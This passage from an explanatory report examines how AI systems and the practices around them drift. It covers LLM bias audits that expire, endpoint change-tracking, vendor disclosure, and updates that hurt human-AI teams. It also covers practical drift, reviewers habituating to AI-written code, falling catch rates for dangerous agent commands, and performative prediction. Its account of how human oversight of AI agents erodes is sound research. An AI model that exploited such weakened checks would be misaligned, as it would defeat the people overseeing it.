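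Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent this snapshot identical prompts and compared nine effects. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts invested. The p-values are for the change in each effect between September 2025 and September 2026 and are corrected for the number of tests.

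| Effect on the amount invested | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 | p, by call | p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
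| Latinx name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

*Compared with a White American name.

In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities about 17,000 euros more on average. A year later the difference was about 13,000 euros, and the model no longer favored French names. Both effects changed at least four times as much over that year as over the following five weeks.

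The two columns of p-values differ because the 5,400 calls use only 36 names. If the model has a quirk about the name Marie Martin, it affects all 150 calls that use that name, so those calls are not 150 independent pieces of evidence. The last column accounts for this, and by that stricter standard no single effect changed significantly. The main evidence for a change is therefore a joint test of all nine effects, which found a significant difference between the two years (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). An auditor could conclude that the pattern of effects had probably changed, but could not tell which effects were responsible.

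Even the joint result needs some caution, because its p-value comes from the standard formula for such tests, which tends to give values that are too small with so few names. Facchini corrected for this by resampling, but only when testing the single effects. Applying the joint test to the September and October 2026 runs would help show how easily it detects a difference between runs only five weeks apart.

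Some of the other models were unstable over short periods. The elite-university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a change that remained significant after the stricter correction. In OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, the effect was 0.27 in the first half of one run and 0.42 in the second half. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so the study does not show how much an unchanged model's results normally vary.

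The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is also unknown. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but no document records such a change in the months in question. In 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, so a substitution by OpenAI cannot be ruled out. Such a substitution would be product drift, even though the model's name was supposed to identify a fixed version.

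### Why audit evidence expires

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the newer model from the same vendor. Each cell shows the elite-university effect as Cohen's d, then the average gap in euros.

| Vendor | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37; 12,966 | 0.34; 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42; 32,141 | 0.41; 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24; 31,421 | 0.77; 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23; 24,084 | 0.51; 19,691 |

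A joint test found that the pattern of effects differed between the old and new models in every pair. Whether the bias grew depends on the measure. At Mistral, the effect size d more than doubled while the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's investments varied much less across founders. DeepSeek's new model showed less bias in how much it gave funded founders but more in whom it funded. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement. Facchini measured both models on the same day only for OpenAI, so in the other pairs the effect of the new model is mixed with a year's other changes.

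Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of when an audit remains good evidence. It depends on whether the audited property belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because vendors train them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organization that is accountable for the system controls changes to the model. When a bias is common to the class and a vendor controls the model, the bias persists but the audit stops being good evidence of it. The vendor determines when this happens, and neither the audit report nor the model's answers show that it has.

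The evidence that this one bias persists is strong. Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October 2026 Facchini tried six models on six pitches and found a significant advantage for these founders in 33 of the 36 combinations. But the study needed a large effect that was present in every model, and such an effect is likely to persist. The preference for French names may have vanished within a single snapshot. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two rounds, so those data fit the theory but did not test a prediction.

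The expiry of evidence matters in practice because some rules rely on evidence staying valid. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini found no vendor that promises a year's notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months for generally available models, Anthropic promises 60 days, and Together AI promises two to three weeks. Google states no minimum for its stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the vendors gave half of what they had promised. Mistral gave three months for mistral-large-2411, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot in January 2027. Vendors can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and none of the standard contracts guarantees a stable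 model, though enterprise customers may have negotiated better terms.

### Tracking 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes more directly and found none at OpenAI, which at first seems to contradict the audit. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it might write. Some vendors report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which vendors serve particular models, and asked for one token of output. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages:

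S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the average log probabilities of token t in two successive sets of 24 readings, and n is the number of different tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. The researchers estimate that monitoring one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Researchers identified 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers over more than four months. Fireworks had nine across 14 endpoints, and Chutes had 11 across 71. All but three affected open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can host. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

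No changes were suspected at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. The average rate across all providers would have meant about six, so OpenAI's endpoints do seem to have been steadier. But if changes are independent, this result is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, which would give a given snapshot a 35% chance of at least one detectable change in a year.

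The two studies also covered mostly different months. The tracking ran from June to December 2025, and the gap between Facchini's two rounds ran from September 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 at any time in the nine months after the tracking stopped.

The studies also differ in what they can detect. To avoid false alarms on live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Facchini's results could come from a much smaller shift, since GPT-4.1's average investment fell by only 4.7%. A change might also affect the answer to a long prompt about a founder without affecting the first token after "x". Both results can therefore be correct. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may not have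 changed, and the audit may have picked up ordinary variation between runs.

Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change in gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure service but found none in the gpt-4o snapshot they show from OpenAI's service. An organization therefore needs to know which company serves its model as well as which company built it.

### What vendors disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could learn of such changes from public information. They scored nine vendors on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

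All nine vendors use versioned names and eight publish a change log, but the logs cover new models much better than changes to existing ones. Only three or four vendors (the paper gives both figures) document changes in a particular version's behavior, and two flag changes relevant to safety. Seven publish quantitative safety results. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. Six have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict it in ways that could discourage independent tests.

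One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure how much vendors disclose, not how stable their models are, so a vendor with a poor score may rarely change its models. Abraham and Bucknall argue that better disclosure is feasible because some companies already provide parts of it. For example, the host Replicate identifies each deployed model by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the version they tested.

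If the vendor discloses an update poorly, the hospital committee that approves changes may never review the change to the reporting model, because nobody at the hospital proposed it.

### When a more accurate model makes a worse team

An update can do harm even if the vendor announces it and it makes the model more accurate. People who check a model's work learn where it tends to fail and focus on those cases. If an update moves the errors to cases they have learned to trust, they may miss more errors than before.

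Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model makes 100 errors per 1,000 X-rays, 80 of them on blurry images from portable scanners. The radiologists know this and catch 90% of the errors on portable images, but only 20% of those on ordinary images. The vendor then supplies a better model that makes 70 errors per 1,000 X-rays, mostly on ordinary images, and the radiologists work as before. The catch rate is the share of errors that the radiologists find and correct, and escaped errors are those that get past them and reach a decision.

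| Per 1,000 X-rays | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on portable images | 80 | 20 |
| Errors on other images | 20 | 50 |
| All errors | 100 | 70 |
| Escaped errors | 24 | 42 |
| Catch rate | 76% | 40% |

The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but escaped errors have risen by three-quarters. If the update had reduced both kinds of error by 30%, escaped errors would have fallen to about 17.

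Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how an AI update affects the performance of a human-AI team in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants in an online game decided whether objects from a simulated production line were defective. They could accept an AI system's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and with practice they learned when to trust the system. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate one. When the new system made mistakes in cases where the old one had been reliable, the team could perform worse than before the update.

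The researchers proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right

In experiments on prediction tasks that included reoffending and deaths in hospital, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Penalizing new errors during training could improve compatibility, but it sometimes reduced accuracy.

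An update can score high on this measure and still be unsafe. In the hospital example, suppose that 30 of the updated model's errors are new, all on ordinary images. The updated model is still correct on 870 of the 900 cases the old model got right, a compatibility of 97%. But the radiologists miss 24 of the 30 new errors because they seldom question the model on ordinary images.

Later studies found the problem in other kinds of model. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), found that new errors can arise even when the data have not shifted, because training is partly random. Echterhoff and colleagues, in *MUSCLE* (2024), trained an added component to preserve language models' correct answers through an update. It reduced the number of answers that went from right to wrong by up to 40% in the update from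 Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Both studies measured models' errors, not how users responded to them, so they do not show whether professionals would miss the new errors as players in a game did.

Such training is also of limited use to a hospital that rents its model. Usually only the vendor can train the model, and the vendor does not know which cases each customer's staff have stopped checking. If the hospital knew when updates happened, it could find the new errors by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after each one. If it measured only the catch rate, it would see a fall from 76% to 40% and might well conclude that its radiologists had become careless, although they were working exactly as before.

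## How working practices change around a model

A catch rate can also fall because reviewers change how they work while the model stays the same. The fullest account of how this happens is of a military accident that involved no machine learning. Studies of people reviewing AI output are newer, mostly concern programming, and can't always separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the model.

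### Practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The attack killed 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's inquiries by congressional investigators. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and controllers in a radar aircraft were responsible for both flights.

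Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct how the safeguards failed. Orders required fighters to check the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any allied aircraft entered. But the helicopters flew to one town in the zone so often that they had an official exception, and nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for the flight in instead of switching to the one for the zone. The operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots' orders listed the aircraft types for which they should turn off anti-jamming mode, but the list omitted Black Hawks. Under the rules of engagement, the lead pilot should have reported the unidentified aircraft to an officer on the radar plane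 and waited for approval to fire. According to the accident report, briefings had simplified these rules, and the pilot neither reported the aircraft nor waited for approval.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, explained the accident in the book *Friendly Fire* (2000) by a process called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes it as a cycle of four stages. The stages differ in how closely groups have to coordinate, and in whether people act on the rules or on what the task in front of them seems to need. The same stages can occur when people review a model's output:

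1. **Design.** People who write rules imagine the worst case, in which every group depends on the others. The hospital's committee imagines a pneumonia model that fails badly, so it requires an independent reading, a recorded verdict and a second radiologist for each disagreement.
2. **Ordinary use.** The worst case hardly ever happens, so much of the procedure looks like wasted effort. Radiologists find that the second reader nearly always sides with the first, while patients wait longer for their results.
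3. **Local adaptation.** Each group keeps the steps that its own work needs. The day shift looks at the score first, and the night shift passes on only serious disagreements. The IT department stops testing small updates because radiologists would surely notice a problem. These habits suit ordinary days, so nothing pushes anyone to give them up.
4. **Failure.** New scanner software alters the images and the model begins to miss pneumonia. Patients' safety now depends on all three groups doing what the procedure says, and each group assumes that the other two are doing so.

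In the third stage, people take the absence of accidents as evidence that the new habits are safe. In *Does this summarise your system development & support ethos?*, Moffatt (2010) quotes Snook: "Each uneventful day that passes reinforces a steadily growing false sense of confidence". After the fourth stage, organizations tend to add more rules, which widens the gap between procedure and everyday work, and the cycle starts again.

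Snook based the theory on a single accident, and Bisbey found almost no empirical research on the theory. The accident also only partly fits the idea that practice drifts away from procedure. Someone in authority had granted the helicopters their exception, and the commander knew about the radio frequency, but nobody had checked these changes against the fighters' orders. An auditor at the hospital could find the same problem if the head of department had approved the night shift's shortcut without telling the IT department, which still relied on the second readings.

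According to later testimony, helicopter pilots complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and asked for a way to talk to the fighters by radio. They got new radios after the shootdown.

### Routines and software that change each other

Snook describes people adapting around fixed rules, much as Rasmussen describes workers drifting toward the safety boundary and Vaughan describes engineers coming to accept O-ring erosion. Information systems researchers add that people also change the software, which then changes their work again.

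Ciborra (1997), in *De profundis?*, used the term "technology drifting" for the surprises that follow the introduction of a new system, which force people to adapt it and sometimes to reinvent it. Hanseth (2005), in *Drifting with Claudio*, recalls asking for a more careful definition and hearing that drift meant "out of control". Ciborra did not see drift as a failure to follow the plan, because in his view managers and staff improvise all the time, and a system comes to work because people look after it, train one another and modify it as new practices emerge. At the hospital, radiologists might discover in the first month that the model flags pacemaker wires as disease, and learn to discount those flags. This habit would improve their reviews, even though no procedure mentions it.

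On Ciborra's view, the written procedure never fully described the work, so it is a poor baseline for measuring drift. A record of what radiologists actually did during the trial would be better. Benbya, Nan and colleagues add in *Complexity and Information Systems Research in the Emerging Digital World* that where people and technology shape each other, the effects take time to appear. A researcher therefore has to follow both over a long period, because comparing the work before and after installation would miss most of what happens.

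Small changes in a routine may also add up unevenly. Pentland and colleagues simulated this in *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes* (2020). They represented a process as a network, then added and removed links a few at a time. The network could reach a state in which one more small change made it suddenly much more complex.

A procedure of ten steps in a fixed order allows only one route. If staff may skip any of five steps, they can follow 32 routes, and the committee tested only one of them. The simulation also predicts that systems with adaptive programming are prone to such bursts and that systems with deterministic programming are not. The researchers offered these predictions for others to test in real organizations.

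### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Depth of review is the practice with the most direct evidence. On the code-sharing site GitHub, programmers propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex.

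The researchers split each person's reviews at the midpoint. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Slightly more than half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The researchers also sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience of AI-written code the reviewer had at the time:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
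| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%.

Greater leniency toward all code can't explain the rise in approvals of AI-written code, because approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the AI-written requests and 37.8% of the human-written ones. By June, approvals of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving AI-written code about 10 percentage points more often. But these are monthly averages across a changing group of reviewers, and only 26 reviewers had enough data for a comparison of their own habits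 over time.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers stop looking closely because earlier code was fine. Another explanation is that reviewers rationally came to trust the agents more. The researchers argue that in that case reviewers would approve more often but inspect as thoroughly as before. Instead, the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

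This argument is weaker than it looks, because comments on code mostly point out problems. If the agents began to write better code, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. The agents' developers did update them during the study, and nobody measured the quality of the code. The typical pull request stayed about the same length, but length is a poor guide to how many mistakes the code contains. Both the model and the practice may have changed, and the data can't show how much of the effect came from each, so the study doesn't show what happens around a fixed model.

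Some of the other results suggest that the reviewers changed. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (between 8.7 and 9.8 points), which would be a coincidence if only one agent had improved. However, all three could have improved, and the comparison is based on 75 reviewer-agent pairs. In a statistical model, approvals also rose with each reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one person.

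The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, since they could not see how long anyone spent reading. They established that reviewers approved more AI-written code and wrote less about it, but it is unknown whether more bad code got through.

Planted errors remove this ambiguity because whoever runs the test knows how many there are. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Code, which used to ask for permission by default before running a command. The website Hyrax reports that participants caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%.

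The quality of the commands can't explain that decline. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to support replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. The decline also happened within single sessions, so it may be ordinary tiredness that passes overnight, whereas organizational drift lasts for months or years.

### Why people check less

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four working professionals, about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Participants described weighing whether a check was worth the time and effort. They checked less when little was at stake, they were in a hurry, the task bored them or they were confident in the AI. They also checked less after the AI had repeatedly done well. One participant, who checked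 the system's work at first and then stopped, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Some participants knew what they were doing at the time, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterward. One of them had relaxed until the AI cited a nonexistent article, and then started verifying things again. These are a few people's memories of their own behavior, so they suggest reasons but don't show how common each one is.

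The researchers then watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the built-in checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 errors. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 tasks the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. They produced evidence that could have exposed the error in only 35 tasks, and they misread it in five of those. A manager who counted how often they ran tests would have thought the review was adequate.

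An obvious failure briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is uncertain because that group had only six people, but it agrees with what the interviewees said about success.

In the same experiment, however, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They may have learned from the feedback, or just from practice with the tasks. Either way, vigilance does not have to decline with experience if people find out what they missed, though the radiologists in stage three of Snook's cycle rarely do.

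People who check less can also get worse at checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need. They call this an instance of the "irony of automation", a phrase from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that the operator of a reliable system gets too little practice to take over when it fails. If that is right, the hospital can reinstate its independent readings in a day, but radiologists who have relied on the score for two years may not read as well as they did during the trial.

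Fewer approvals or checks need not mean less oversight, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The interruptions could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes.

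### Thresholds, staffing and other practices

Practices other than review can also change around a model. A hospital department that receives too many flags might raise the alert threshold, so that radiologists see fewer of the model's uncertain cases. Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems cannot show how often this happens, because the thresholds stayed the same throughout. A similar change has been documented in programming. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, for most subscription plans, a classifier would decide by default which actions needed a person's approval. Users had been approving 97% of requests, but most of those were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Customers on the Enterprise plan kept the old default. On the affected plans, a firm whose risk assessment assumed that a programmer approved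 every command would have had to revise the assessment or change the setting back.

Rules for overriding a model can loosen or tighten too. The hospital might at first let any radiologist overrule the score and later require a written reason, which would discourage disagreement. Kopanitsa counted how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts at two of the four systems, but the counts don't show whether the rules had changed. The rules of engagement in Iraq are a clearer example, since pilots had learned a shorter version of the conditions for firing.

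Staffing affects how much time each case gets. The longer waits in the code-review study are consistent with a shortage of reviewers, but Yu and colleagues had no data on staffing. AI output can also exceed what any staff could review. The blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* calculates that engineers at the company would need 424 hours to read a week of their AI output.

People use workarounds when an official safeguard takes too much effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to constant permission requests. Some turn the requests off. Mitchell and colleagues describe subtler shortcuts, such as experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. These shortcuts don't change the written procedure,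 and a record of approvals would look normal.

Finally, an organization can start using a model on cases for which nobody assessed it. Vanderbilt's hospital deliberately extended its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients on a known date, which greatly increased false alarms. But when a radiologist tries the pneumonia model on children's X-rays because it seems to work, nobody records the date. If the habit spreads, analysts may later see the change in the inputs and attribute it to a change in the patient population.

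### When less checking is justified

Reviewers who check a reliable model less may be behaving sensibly, since their time has other uses. Let e be the chance that the model is wrong on a case, c the chance that a full review catches the error, L the harm done by an escaped error and k the cost of the review. A full review is worth doing when

e × c × L > k

Suppose a full review of an X-ray takes five minutes and catches three-quarters of the model's errors. If the model is wrong on 10% of X-rays, radiologists catch one error for every 13 reviews, or about 67 minutes of work. If it is wrong on 1%, they catch one for every 133 reviews, or about 11 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed pneumonia does and what else the radiologists could do in that time. The interviewees who skipped checks on trivial tasks were making a rough version of this calculation,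 and Dissanayake and colleagues accept that such delegation can be reasonable.

The calculation depends on the estimate of e, which people can easily get wrong. If n independent checks turn up no errors, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A radiologist who has thoroughly checked 300 X-rays and found no errors can therefore put the model's error rate below about 1%, assuming they would have caught every error. If they would have caught only 40% of errors, the limit rises to about 2.5%. X-rays that the radiologist approved without looking don't count as checks. People who check lightly through an uneventful year learn little about hidden errors, which is the flaw in the confidence that Snook described.

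A hospital would therefore get good evidence for reducing review by having radiologists read a random sample of recent images without seeing the model's score, and later comparing their readings with the patients' final diagnoses. The sample needs enough cases of each important kind, because 300 good results on ordinary images reveal little about blurry ones from portable scanners. The cases must also have been scored by the version of the model now in use. The code reviewers in 2025 may have been right to trust the updated agents more, but their experience with earlier versions was weak evidence for that trust.

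The hospital also needs to know c, which it can measure by planting known errors among the model's outputs and counting how many the radiologists find. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse, and that people may work to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

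Relaxing a check on this evidence is safest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and where somebody keeps fully reviewing a sample. Suppose the department reads 1,000 X-rays a week and fully reviews a random 100. At an error rate of 1%, it would find about three errors a month. If the rate rose to 5%, it would find about 15, and somebody would probably notice within a few weeks. If the committee approves this arrangement, it has judged the system safe under the new practice, and later drift should be measured from that practice. Radiologists who had simply stopped checking might have been just as right about the model, but without a sample they could not have seen the errors increase.

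## How acting on predictions distorts the evidence about a model

The department's random sample of X-rays is good evidence because each patient either had pneumonia at the time of the X-ray or did not, and no later treatment can change that. A model that predicts the future is harder to check. The hospital's second model estimates which ward patients will need intensive care, and staff treat the patients it flags to prevent that. The records then don't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Most research on this problem uses mathematics or simulation, and little evidence comes from working hospitals.

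### When better care makes a model look worse

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients the ward model flags would deteriorate and need intensive care without early treatment, and that early treatment prevents half of these cases. At first, staff treat every flagged patient, so 20 of every 100 deteriorate. A year later, they treat only half of them. Of the 50 treated patients, 10 deteriorate, and of the 50 untreated patients, 20 do, for a total of 30. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be correct, has risen from 20% to 30% because staff treat fewer flagged patients.

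| Flagged patients treated | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Precision | Share of all events flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 20% | 67% | 0.79 |
| Half | 30 | 30% | 75% | 0.84 |
| None | 40 | 40% | 80% | 0.87 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row, but all three accuracy measures improve as staff treat fewer people. A manager who saw only the precision might credit a recent software update for the improvement, even though 10 more patients per thousand had gone to intensive care.

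For an untreated risk r, a share of flagged patients treated a, and a share of events that treatment prevents e,

measured precision = r × (1 − a × e)

The hospital sees only the result, and it can't work out r without knowing whom the staff treated and how well the treatment works. The formula also assumes that staff choose whom to treat without regard to risk. If the 50 patients they treated included all 40 who would otherwise deteriorate, only 20 events would occur, and treating fewer people would have done no harm.

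### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested.

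Standard machine learning assumes data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model.

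The ward example can show how retraining reaches such a point. Suppose staff treat all the flagged patients when their predicted risk is 40%, and proportionally fewer when it is lower. Each time the hospital retrains the model, the new prediction is the rate at which patients deteriorated while staff acted on the previous prediction.

| Model | Predicted risk | Flagged patients treated | Flagged patients who deteriorate |
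|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| After one retraining | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After two | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| After three | 25% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Stable point | 26.7% | 66.7% | 26.7% |

At the stable point, the prediction matches the outcome exactly, but about seven more patients in every hundred deteriorate than under the original model, which predicted twice the observed rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from them. Agreement with the outcomes therefore doesn't prove that a model is useful.

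Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. Training minimizes the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. γ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining settles at a stable point if people react mildly enough to changes in the model. In the ward example, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable point.

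If people react too strongly to predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose staff treat patients only when their predicted risk is above 30%. The original model predicts 40% for every patient, so staff treat everyone and 20% deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 20%, so staff treat nobody and 40% deteriorate. The next model predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Hospitals often act on thresholds, but retraining may be more stable when a model gives thousands of patients different scores, because a small change in the scores moves only a few of them across the threshold.

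A stable model may not be the most accurate one possible. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. In the ward example, this model would predict a risk of 32.5%, and about 24% of patients would deteriorate. It loses some accuracy by predicting too high, but gains more because the extra treatment makes deterioration rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. Greater accuracy in this sense does not necessarily leave people better off. The extra treatment helps patients, but a bank could make its model more accurate by overstating the risk of borrowers who were already likely to default, since higher interest rates would make their defaults more certain.

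The theory has two gaps that matter for organizational drift. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory compares models in use only with one another, never with having no model. Introducing a stable model may have changed a great deal, even though retraining it changes nothing. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data when an organization uses it. On the ward, the same model led to 20 events in one year and 30 in another because the staff had changed their habits, so the map D(θ) itself had changed. The original theory covers how people respond to a model but not how that response drifts, though Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the environment has a memory.

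### Accurate models that do harm

A model can also harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumors, who are predicted to survive longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

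Suppose, as an invented example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months. Withholding radiotherapy from the second group lowers its survival to 30%. The model's AUROC then rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the gap between the groups has widened. Anyone who took the higher AUROC as a sign of success would continue a policy that causes 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors.

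Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients they expect to do badly. Whether this harms patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them, which a prediction of survival cannot show.

The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor grows fast. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups. Because the mix of patients stays the same, any change in the AUROC comes from a change in that group's outcomes, which makes it possible to work out what a rise or fall means.

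| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

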